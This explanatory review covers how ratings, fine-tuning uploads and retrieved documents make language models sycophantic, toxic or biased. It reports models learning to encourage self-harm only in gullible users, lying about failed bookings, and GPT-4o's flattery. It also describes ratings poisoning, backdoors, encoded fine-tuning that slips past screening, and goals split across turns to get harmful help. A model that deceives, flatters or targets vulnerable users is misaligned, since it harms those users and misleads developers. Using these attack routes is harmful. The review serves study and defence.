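In real therapy-like conversations, many people would dislike being encouraged to harm themselves or others. The researchers therefore ran a version in which only some users rewarded such encouragement. Those users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have earned bad ratings from nearly all users, so the model got the best ratings by treating the two groups differently. The same thing happened when the descriptions didn't call the vulnerable users gullible.

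Williams and colleagues then tried two safeguards. Mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training did little, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to stop lying about failed bookings and instead talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests also missed much of the harm. On two sycophancy tests and RealToxicityPrompts, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but did not fix the behavior in the therapy-like setting, so a developer relying on these tests could have thought the safeguard was working.

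The toxicity result could mean that the model didn't become more abusive, or that it did so only with the users it had learned to target, whom RealToxicityPrompts doesn't represent. The experiment shows what training can do when ratings reward harmful answers, but it involved no real people, so it doesn't show how many users give such ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case with real users is an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

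OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified version with two signals shows how that could happen:

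total reward = primary score + w × thumbs score

Suppose a frank answer gets a primary score of 1.0 and a thumbs score of 0.2, while a flattering answer gets 0.7 and 0.8. The total is the primary score plus the thumbs score times a weight w. If w is 0.2, the frank answer wins by 1.04 to 0.86. If w is 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 1.18 to 1.12, even though its primary score is lower.

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights. The update also combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. Ratings probably contributed to the problem, but the episode doesn't show how much.

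OpenAI's automatic tests before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the updated model to get good ones. If users were rewarding flattery, it would have shown up in the test as an improvement.

OpenAI's launch process included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because users had responded well. It released the update on April 24 and 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27, and began a full rollback the next day.

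Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. For GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the main GPT-5 model a sycophancy score of 0.052 on a fixed set of messages, down from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less for paying ones.

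On a set of difficult conversations, the main GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding hateful threats. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to users' ratings, but the result is a good reason not to treat lower sycophancy as evidence of lower toxicity.

### Whether people reward toxic answers

There is less evidence on toxicity than on sycophancy, and it is mixed. *EvalTree* (2025) examined votes in Chatbot Arena where OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged only one of the two answers as toxic. Voters preferred the flagged answer 51% of the time and the other answer 28% of the time, and the rest were ties. A reward model fitted to those votes, excluding ties, would give the flagged answer a 64% chance of winning.

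Many of these voters may have chosen the toxic answer because it did what they asked, while the other answer was often a refusal, and not because they enjoyed the toxicity. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) also found that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. Relabeling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss of general performance. The original votes were therefore probably making models trained on them more harmful, whatever the voters' reasons.

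Other groups of raters have different preferences. Reddit users prefer jokes and informality, while the annotators of two research datasets dislike them, according to *What's In My Human Feedback?*. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), people were more likely to reject the more toxic answer, though chosen and rejected answers overlapped heavily in toxicity. Written feedback can also reward harm. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that the user messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than others, and that some users praised a model to encourage it to do something harmful.

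Training on preferences can also reduce toxicity and bias, sometimes by a lot, as in the 4chan experiment and OpenAI's study of user names. The main risk is therefore that some ratings undo part of this benefit.

### Stereotypes in reward models

Elle tested seven open reward models for bias, using data mostly from 2024. In one test, the reward models scored the possible answers to questions from American opinion surveys. Elle turned the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The reward models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from closest to least close match was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched Southerners with less formal education.

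The reward models differed more on stereotypes. The questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, are about people from different groups, and some can't be answered from the information given. A reward model can favor a stereotyped answer, an unstereotyped one or "unknown". Two of the seven reward models tended to favor stereotyped answers, and two tended to favor "unknown".

UltraRM did well on BBQ but consistently favored stereotypes on StereoSet, a test that offers a stereotyped sentence, an anti-stereotyped one and an irrelevant one. Three other reward models picked each type of sentence about equally often. This doesn't necessarily make them less biased, because a model that often prefers an irrelevant sentence probably hasn't interpreted the question correctly. Prompting the reward models to represent a particular group barely changed the opinions they favored and didn't reliably reduce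 stereotyping.

These biases may come from pretraining rather than from raters, since developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. Elle also didn't use the seven reward models to train any assistants, so the study doesn't show how much of their bias would reach users.

### Differences between groups of raters

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether ratings depend on who gives them. Its 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, rated answers that a model without safety filtering had written to prompts about gender. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotyped than women did. Age, politics and ethnicity had no clear effect on toxicity ratings.

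The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on women's ratings and, separately, on men's. The models trained on women's ratings were less toxic, but only by 0.035 on the study's scale. In this study, the raters' gender mattered much less than whether the models were trained on toxicity ratings at all. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, about seven times as much.

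The method of combining ratings had a larger effect:

| What the researchers trained on | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping every rating worked 53% better than majority voting. But averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, so averages don't always hide a minority's view. Suppose two people rate an answer's toxicity 2 out of 5 and a third rates it 5. The average is 3, which reflects the third person's strong objection, while a majority vote gives 2. Requiring agreement may have done badly partly because it left so little data to train on.

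Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings lose information in a similar way, because they don't record how strongly someone feels. Training with the five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when the scale was reduced to two options and neutral ratings were dropped.

### Deliberate attempts to plant content

Some people may rate answers dishonestly to change a model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a single user with no special access could use prompts and ratings to change a small model's answers for everyone. They planted false facts, fake financial news and insecure code this way, but didn't test whether the method could make a model prejudiced or abusive.

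In the test with invented facts, 200 of the 2,000 training examples, or 10%, were planted. One person would struggle to supply 10% of the ratings on a service with hundreds of millions of users, but a smaller share may be enough, because the pretraining experiments with planted documents showed that the number of examples can matter more than their share.

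## Fine-tuning on datasets that customers upload

Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI sell services that let companies fine-tune their own versions of a model, and developers can also download an open model and fine-tune it themselves. A company that does this chooses all the data for that stage, so nobody else's examples dilute the flaws in it, whereas one person's dishonest ratings on a popular chatbot are mixed with those of millions of honest users.

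Customers usually upload a file of example conversations, each ending in the kind of reply they want. A shop might use transcripts of its support chats. Cheruvu and colleagues describe several ways toxic material can get into such a file. An attacker may have planted it in a dataset on a public site, or a supplier may have sold the customer bad data. Even without an attacker, people who collect conversations from forums such as Reddit can collect abusive ones too.

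### How a small dataset can undo post-training

Fine-tuning starts with a finished assistant and adjusts its weights to make the replies in the customer's file more likely. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the customized model uses

W + B × A

in its place, where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 32 columns wide and A is 32 rows high, they contain 262,144 numbers between them, only 1.6% as many.

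An adapter this small can still change a model's behavior a lot. Post-training makes hostile text unlikely but not impossible, and ordinary fine-tuning measures only how well the model predicts the customer's replies. If a change to the weights improves those predictions but also weakens the model's politeness, the training doesn't correct for it.

### Toxic conversations in the file

Cheruvu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on small talk between crowdworkers, then repeated the training with toxic examples mixed in. In one test, 12,000 of the 40,000 examples contained offensive replies, such as insults, threats and hate speech. In the other, 2,200 of the 22,000 examples had subtler faults, with replies that agreed with abuse, voiced a biased opinion or ignored signs that someone was at risk. The table shows how often the models gave toxic responses to 1,000 toxic inputs, averaged over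 three rounds of training.

| Model | Clean data, first test | 30% offensive | Clean data, second test | 10% subtler faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot (400 million weights) | 4.6% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 69.9% |
| BART (140 million) | 2.5% | 22.8% | 10.0% | 79.8% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat (7 billion) | 8.8% | 50.8% | 13.1% | 59.6% |

Meta had safety-trained LLaMA-2-Chat, but the offensive examples affected it more than they affected the two smaller models. It did best of the three in the second test, but its rate rose from 13.1% to 59.6% with only a tenth of the file contaminated. The tests used different inputs and classifiers, so the results don't prove that subtle toxicity is easier to learn than insults.

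The rates stayed near zero on non-toxic inputs. But in the experiment on retraining a chatbot on its conversations, contaminating 30% of the conversations led a small chatbot to give toxic replies to 22% of non-toxic inputs. The difference may arise because Cheruvu and colleagues took their polite and toxic examples from separate collections, and crowdworkers' small talk is very different from a Reddit quarrel. A model can therefore learn to be toxic only in conversations that resemble the toxic examples.

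If the classifier was as accurate on these replies as on its own test data, correcting for its errors would raise the 50.8% to about 77%. But the toxic inputs came from the same collections as the toxic training examples, so they probably triggered what the models had learned more often than other toxic inputs would.

### Replacing bad replies instead of deleting them

One remedy is to delete toxic examples before training. To find them, Cheruvu and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-Chat whether it would be safe to continue each conversation, and flagged those for which it answered "no". They also tried OpenAI's moderation tool. The next table shows how often LLaMA-2-Chat gave toxic responses to toxic inputs after each remedy.

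| Remedy | Offensive, LLaMA detector | Subtler faults, LLaMA detector | Offensive, OpenAI tool | Subtler faults, OpenAI tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete flagged examples | 28.2% | 44.1% | 38.0% | 53.0% |
| Replace flagged replies with a stock reply | 0.9% | 6.5% | 7.3% | 14.4% |
| Replace them with tailored replies | 7.1% | 7.6% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Stock reply plus preference training | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
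| Tailored replies plus preference training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 15.4% | 9.7% |

Deleting the flagged examples helped surprisingly little, even with the better detector, probably because this also removes most of the hostile messages. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the 12,000 offensive examples. Deletion leaves 1,200, which may be almost the only remaining examples of how to answer a hostile message. If the developer replaces the flagged replies instead, the file still contains the 1,200 bad examples, but also 10,800 in which a similar message gets a decent answer.

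The stock reply was a vague apology and a thank-you, which worked well but would soon annoy users. Another LLaMA-2-Chat model wrote the tailored replies, giving an empathetic answer to each message. These replies generally made the finished chatbot more coherent but also somewhat more likely to give toxic responses.

The preference training used pairs of replies to the same message, with the replacement marked as better and the original toxic reply as worse. It seems to have taught the model a general preference that also covered toxic examples the detector had missed. Without the replacement replies in the earlier fine-tuning, however, preference training left the rate in the second test at 30.9%, compared with 3.2% for the full method.

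The researchers then deliberately weakened the detector. When it missed 85% of the examples that disregarded risk, the full method still kept the rate at 9.8%. When it missed 85% of the examples that agreed with abuse, which were the most common kind, the rate was 46%. That is only a modest improvement on the 59.6% without any remedy, although Cheruvu and colleagues describe their method as tolerating this much bias in a detector.

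The full method roughly doubled the training time, from 1.22 to 2.49 hours in one setting. When attackers tried to get toxic messages past the filters during retraining on conversations, the method cut the toxic response rate on toxic inputs from 54.8% to 0.6%, while the filter from the original experiment cut it only to 18.1%.

### Harmless data and toxicity

Cheruvu and colleagues used a model fine-tuned on clean small talk as their baseline, so they didn't measure whether the clean data itself had done any damage. Qi and colleagues had found in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken the safety training of models such as Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. Later research showed that the choice of harmless examples matters. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), He and colleagues found in 2024 that training a model on harmless examples that looked similar to harmful ones inside the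 model made it less safe.

Much of that research tested whether models would comply with dangerous requests. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell measured toxicity instead in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024). They trained adapters for six small open models on Dolly, a public dataset of 15,000 instructions and answers that isn't meant to contain anything toxic. They gave each model 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 chosen for severe toxicity, and used a hate speech classifier to score the output.

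| Model | Before the developer's post-training | After it | After further training on Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | Not public | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Not public | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Fine-tuning on Dolly made five of the six models more toxic. Llama-2-7B's toxicity fell slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. These toxicity rates come from a harsh test, and they were lower on prompts drawn at random. For example, Gemma-2B's rate on random prompts rose from 0.5% to 3.7%.

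Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. A model might forget its safety training and drift back toward its earlier behavior, or it might learn something from Dolly itself, in which case different models should end up with similar rates. Their results partly fit both. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B returned nearly to their rates from before post-training, but Gemma-2B went well past its earlier rate, which forgetting alone can't explain. The six models' rates also ended up closer together than they had started. Each model had only one training run, so this evidence is tentative.

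The researchers also tested 12 popular models that other people had fine-tuned and shared on the website Hugging Face, none of which came with published safety results. Some findings were predictable, such as an "uncensored" Llama-2-7B producing toxic text 10% of the time, but others were not. A Gemma-2-2B modified to refuse less produced toxic text only 0.8% of the time, barely more than the original. On the most toxic prompts, a version of Llama-3.1-8B adapted for German was less toxic than the original, while one adapted for Chinese was more toxic. The training data for these models was often unknown, so the comparison shows that toxicity can change after customization but doesn't explain why.

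*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, could also become more toxic after fine-tuning. A version trained on Dolly threatened to kill a user for voting and made a crude sexual insult, neither of which the researchers saw from the original model. The fine-tuned version refused most of the harmful requests in the test, so a developer who counted only refusals could have missed the problem.

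### Harmless data that teaches discrimination

Harmless examples can also make a model biased. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small models on about 1,000 questions and answers about subjects such as animal breeding, where it is normal to choose by sex. They then asked the models about situations involving people, such as fairness at work. The share of discriminatory or otherwise harmful answers was 0.6% to 3.4% before fine-tuning, depending on the model, and 29.2% to 51.1% afterwards.

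The formula for an adapter helps explain why. Suppose the model represents a question internally as a row of numbers, h. Before fine-tuning, a layer turns it into h × W. Afterwards, the result is

h × W + h × B × A

If a question about choosing a calf and one about choosing an employee have similar values of h, the adapter changes both in a similar way, even if the file mentions only calves. Bakman and colleagues found that the models did represent the two kinds of question similarly. When the researchers made these representations less similar during training, discrimination fell in most cases.

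The researchers wrote the test questions to resemble the training questions, so there is no reason to expect a livestock chatbot to discriminate in half of its ordinary conversations. To see whether the similar wording explained the result, they reworded the questions in a parallel experiment on privacy. The rewording reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

They also looked for the problem in Dolly, picking 391 questions that ask the reader to choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Training on these made models worse at questions about fairness between groups than training on 391 random Dolly examples did. This makes the result more relevant to customers, who may well upload product comparisons or shortlists.

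Adding general safety examples to the training data didn't reliably help in the privacy experiment, even when they outnumbered the original examples four to one. Adding 50 good answers about the affected subject brought the rate of harmful answers back to about its original level. But a developer has to know which subject is affected, and a general test may not reveal it. After the animal-breeding training, at most 1.8% of answers on a standard test of general misconduct were harmful.

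### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can also make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money.

Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one area can make it behave badly in others. One explanation is that the model contains a malicious persona, which the bad examples make more active. This fits the idea that a language model predicts text partly by inferring what kind of person is writing. Someone who keeps giving insecure code to people who trust them may well be malicious, and a malicious person would also give bad advice about money and health.

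Most tests of emergent misalignment use a handful of open questions and report one overall rate, which says little about toxicity or bias. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, including insecure code and bad financial advice, and excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behavior, they calculated

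shift = (new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. If a model discriminated in 10% of its answers before training, a shift of 0.2 would raise that to 28%.

| Model | Shift in abusive content | Shift in discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.644 | 0.698 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.311 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.178 | 0.245 |
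| Gemma-3-12B | 0.173 | 0.207 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.162 | 0.224 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.191 | 0.170 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.000 | −0.001 |

In most of these models, bad examples on unrelated subjects increased both abuse and discrimination. The separate measurements matter because the usual eight questions can miss such changes. On average, models trained on insecure code scored zero on those questions, but their shift in discrimination was 0.18.

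Some of the shifts may not be real changes in bias. Ministral-3-14B also got worse at ordinary tasks, and a less capable model will make more mistakes on questions about stereotypes. Most prompts in the test of abusive content either requested insults or gave the model a hateful statement to agree or disagree with, so the test doesn't show how the models treat polite users. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once per dataset.

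The two newest models changed least, but this doesn't show that newer models are safe. The adapter may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because it modified the attention component in only 16 of that model's 64 layers, as the other layers work differently. Training on good answers to the same questions caused almost no shift in any of the models, so the damage came from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. This is more reassuring than the Dolly results, although the models, data and tests were all different.

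The 49 dataset files that Domingues and colleagues collected cover health, law, politics and many other subjects, but none of the categories is for stereotypes or hate speech. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a file of prejudiced answers would make a model malicious in other ways. The closest evidence is Cheruvu and colleagues' second test, which included biased opinions as one of three kinds of bad example. That test measured only whether the model learned the same faults as the examples.

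### Attempts to reproduce and reverse it

Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment, but its size varies widely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026). Rao, Gong and colleagues also reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), but they found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the dataset and consider the evidence for it less robust than earlier papers claimed.

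Researchers disagree about how easy it is to reverse emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, reports that a little further fine-tuning easily reduces it. When Rao and colleagues controlled for reply length, however, most of this apparently quick recovery disappeared. Mixing good examples into the training data suppresses emergent misalignment on the standard test, but *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) reports that the bad behavior returns when a prompt resembles the original training data. A customer could easily send such prompts, since people usually fine-tune a model for the kind of request they expect to make.

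### Screening uploads

A provider can check a customer's file before training or test the finished model afterwards. The experiments are better evidence of what such checks might miss than of what providers now reject. The weights of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are not public, so the outside researchers who fine-tuned them must have used commercial services that accepted both the insecure code and the Dolly dataset at the time. Providers may have tightened their checks since.

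Ordinary moderation tools are poorly suited to screening these datasets. The version of OpenAI's tool that Cheruvu and colleagues tested caught 84% of the examples with biased opinions, 70% of those that agreed with abuse and 37% of those that disregarded risk. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, their own LLaMA detectors averaged 90.3%, compared with 74.5% for OpenAI's tool and 70% for Perspective API.

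Even a perfect toxicity detector would not have flagged the animal-breeding examples, because nothing in them is toxic. Someone may also design a file to look harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* summarizes two methods of doing this. Halawi and colleagues (2024) encoded harmful requests and replies so that each training example looked innocuous. Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmless requests paired with replies that first refused and then complied. This training bypassed defenses that act only on the beginning of a reply.

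The effect of a file can also depend on what else the customer trains on. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that planted examples with little effect by themselves could create a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of the same kind. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular cue. The clean examples may help the model associate the unwanted behavior with the cue rather than the task. The researchers used small models, and unrelated clean data didn't produce the effect by itself. Still, a provider that tests each part of a dataset separately could approve every part and miss their combined effect.

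Testing the fine-tuned model avoids some of these problems, and Hawkins and colleagues recommend testing models both before and after fine-tuning. But the tests have to cover the right behavior. Counting refusals would have missed GPT-4o-mini's threats, and a test of general misconduct would have missed the discrimination that Bakman and colleagues found.

### Who is exposed

When a customer fine-tunes a model on a provider's service, the service creates a separate version of the model, so a bad file normally affects only the people who use that customer's product. The harm is much more contained than harm from toxic pretraining data, but it can still be serious if the product is a chatbot for children or people in distress.

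The harm spreads further if the customer shares the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) considers a well-meaning developer who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards and then publishes it or offers it to others online. In September 2024, the 12 shared models that Hawkins and colleagues tested together had about 64,000 downloads a month. The Chinese version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was more toxic than the original on the harshest prompts, accounted for about 41,000 of those downloads.

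Sharing the dataset can expose even more people, since each developer who downloads it can train a different model on it. The results may then differ from model to model, as they did for the six models trained on Dolly.

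## Messages, documents and photographs supplied in a session

Most of what people give a chatbot enters only its context, where it can make replies more toxic or biased without changing the model's weights. Fine-tuning data, by contrast, keeps affecting a model long after training ends.

### How context changes a reply

The simplest effect is that models tend to continue in the tone of the text they are given, as GPT-2 did with toxic openings, although post-training weakens this tendency.

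Models also imitate examples. If a prompt contains four film reviews, each followed by a one-word verdict, the model will usually give the fifth review a one-word verdict too. It can copy a prejudice in the same way. In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave models the records of American students and asked them to predict whether another student's reading score was high or low. In the most biased version, every girl in the records had a high score and every boy a low one. Most of the models made less fair predictions when the collection contained more of these false records.

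A model may also treat a document as evidence, which is usually what the user wants. The trouble starts when the document states a stereotype and the model has little else to go on. In simplified form,

new odds = old odds × how much better the document fits one answer than the other

Suppose a man and a woman arrive late for a meeting, and someone asks a model which of them is the secretary. The model starts with even odds. It then processes a sentence claiming that women make better secretaries, and treats that sentence as three times as likely to appear if the woman is the secretary than if the man is. This moves the odds to 3 to 1, a 75% probability for the woman. A careful reader would have kept the odds even, because a general claim about women isn't evidence about which of these two people is the secretary.

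All these effects end when the text leaves the context, such as when the user starts a new chat. They last longer if the product saves the text as a memory or the company later trains on the conversation. The system can also retrieve a document from a shared collection whenever anyone asks a related question.

### Agreement with offensive messages

Early chatbots often agreed with offensive messages. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) had two models write the next reply in 2,000 Reddit threads. The models were DialoGPT, trained on 147 million Reddit threads, and the original GPT-3. Crowdworkers labeled which comments were offensive and which replies agreed with earlier comments. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

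The models may have learned from Reddit to agree with offensive comments more often than with safe ones. People's replies there agreed with 42% of the offensive comments and 13% of the safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people who dislike an offensive comment tend to ignore it, so most of the replies a model trains on come from people who agree with it.

Training on polite conversations didn't solve the problem. The researchers also tested a version of BlenderBot that Facebook had fine-tuned on friendly chats between crowdworkers. On 250 threads ending in an offensive comment, human raters found 13.6% of BlenderBot's replies offensive, compared with 26.0% of DialoGPT's. But BlenderBot agreed with the offensive comment more often, in 26.0% of threads compared with 21.2% for DialoGPT. Many of BlenderBot's replies began with phrases like "I know right?", which a classifier that scores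 each message separately would rate as harmless. Training DialoGPT further on replies that were both inoffensive and neutral reduced its agreement rate to 17.2%.

In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) measured toxic replies on a larger scale. They sent two chatbots a million comments each from 4chan's politically incorrect board and from several Reddit communities, and scored every message and reply with Perspective API. The rates below are calculated from their published counts.

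| Source of messages | Chatbot | Toxic replies to toxic messages | Toxic replies to other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | BlenderBot (small) | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| 4chan | TwitterBot | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| Reddit, politics | BlenderBot (small) | 6.5% | 1.2% |
| Reddit, politics | TwitterBot | 13.1% | 1.7% |

A toxic message always made a toxic reply more likely. But most of BlenderBot's toxic replies on the 4chan data followed messages that Perspective rated non-toxic, because there were many more of them. The non-toxic messages that led to toxic replies were often questions, and many concerned race, gender or politics. Some were probably hostile in ways that Perspective doesn't detect.

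These chatbots did not have the kind of post-training that modern assistants get, so their rates are mainly of historical interest. There is much less evidence on whether current assistants respond to a hostile user with hostility, refuse to continue or calm the user down. A good test would send the same complaint politely and abusively and compare the replies. Most safety tests instead measure whether a model refuses to help with something harmful.

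### Long conversations

A model that refuses once may still comply later. In *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026) tested whether models would help with a malicious goal if the user spread it over a conversation. They kept only goals that required substantial help, a usable product such as working code, and at least three stages. One scenario involved grooming a particular teenager and introducing them to drugs.

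A language model turned each goal into a plan averaging 4.2 steps. Another model then played the user, following the plan and basing each request on the assistant's previous answers. For comparison, the researchers also put the whole goal into a single message. A classifier checked whether the assistant had given harmful help in each of 132 test scenarios.

| Model | Whole goal in one message | Goal spread over a conversation |
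|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% | 14.39% |

A longer conversation gives an assistant more chances to slip, but this can't explain the whole increase. If each of four replies had the same 9.85% risk as Llama's single reply, the risk for the conversation would be

1 − (1 − 0.0985)⁴ ≈ 34%

which is far below 86%.

The experiment doesn't quite show that long conversations weaken a model's standards, because dividing a goal into steps also makes each request look more innocent. A worried parent, for example, might well ask what would make a lonely teenager trust a stranger. To separate the two explanations, researchers could send the same final request with and without the earlier conversation and compare the answers.

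The study also used simulated users, and its score measures models' help with malicious goals. A model could score badly while remaining courteous, so the results provide little evidence about whether assistants become ruder or more prejudiced as a chat goes on.

Guo and colleagues also trained a small model to monitor the conversation and add advice to the assistant's context, such as to ask what the user intends or steer toward a safer subject. This cut the harm rate to 9.85% for Llama and 0.76% for each of the other two. Llama's refusals of harmless requests rose only from 8.9% to 11.6%. In a separate test of common misconceptions, the monitor also stopped Qwen3-4B from claiming that all Hispanics speak Spanish.

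### How a document reaches the model

A user can paste a short document into a chat, but a company's archive of reviews, support tickets or reports is too long for that. So many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds a few relevant passages and gives the model only those.

First, a program cuts the documents into chunks of, say, 250 words. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the embedding model does the same to the question, and the program calculates how similar it is to each chunk:

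similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the list for the question and d is the list for the chunk. A similarity of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. The program puts the most similar chunks, often five or ten, into the context along with the question, and the model writes its answer.

None of these steps checks whether a passage is fair. A sentence that stereotypes secretaries may be an excellent match for a question about a secretary.

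### Changing the share of biased documents

Hu and colleagues made six versions of each document collection, increasing the biased share from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama models. A biased share of 20% was enough to cause biased answers, and fairness generally fell further as the share rose.

Hu and colleagues used BBQ, the social bias test that Elle gave to reward models, in one of their tests. They made each biased document by attaching the stereotyped answer to one of BBQ's unanswerable questions. The models therefore read prejudiced answers to questions much like the ones in the test, which made it a harsher test than one using an ordinary archive.

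Even when the collection contained no biased documents, models were often less fair than they were with no documents at all, because they chose "unknown" less often. The researchers think that retrieved documents make a model more confident. The models may also have imitated the clean documents, which all gave definite answers because they came from BBQ questions that have one.

Removing only the best-known kinds of bias from the documents was not enough either. GPT-4o answered some questions about race less fairly when the biased documents were about nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity.

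Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, extended this work to 16 models and three languages. Their collection contained 64,142 single sentences. Each stereotype, such as a claim that women can't drive, had an opposite that made the same claim about men. For every BBQ question, the system retrieved ten sentences. The researchers then scored the answers to unanswerable questions:

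bias score = 100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) ÷ number of questions

A model that always answered "unknown" would score 0. The next table shows the scores on questions about gender for two versions of Qwen2.5.

| Stereotyped share of the documents | 7 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 10.0 | −2.4 |
| 0% | 10.2 | −8.4 |
| 25% | 11.5 | −5.3 |
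| 50% | 15.4 | −3.1 |
| 75% | 20.7 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 24.0 | 4.6 |

All the sentences in the 0% row's collection state the opposite stereotype, so the collection isn't neutral. They moved the larger model's answers further in the counter-stereotyped direction, but barely changed the smaller model's score compared with using no documents.

All 16 models showed more gender bias when every document was a stereotype. The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion weights, went from −0.5 to 12.2, and OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, rose from 2.1 to 9.7. The prompt had described the retrieved sentences as "social impressions" that might contain stereotypes and had instructed the models to concentrate on the question. Such a general warning evidently doesn't offer much protection.

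The stereotypes affected answers much less when the question contained enough information to answer it. A vague question about which of two job applicants is likely to be better with children is therefore riskier than asking what their references say.

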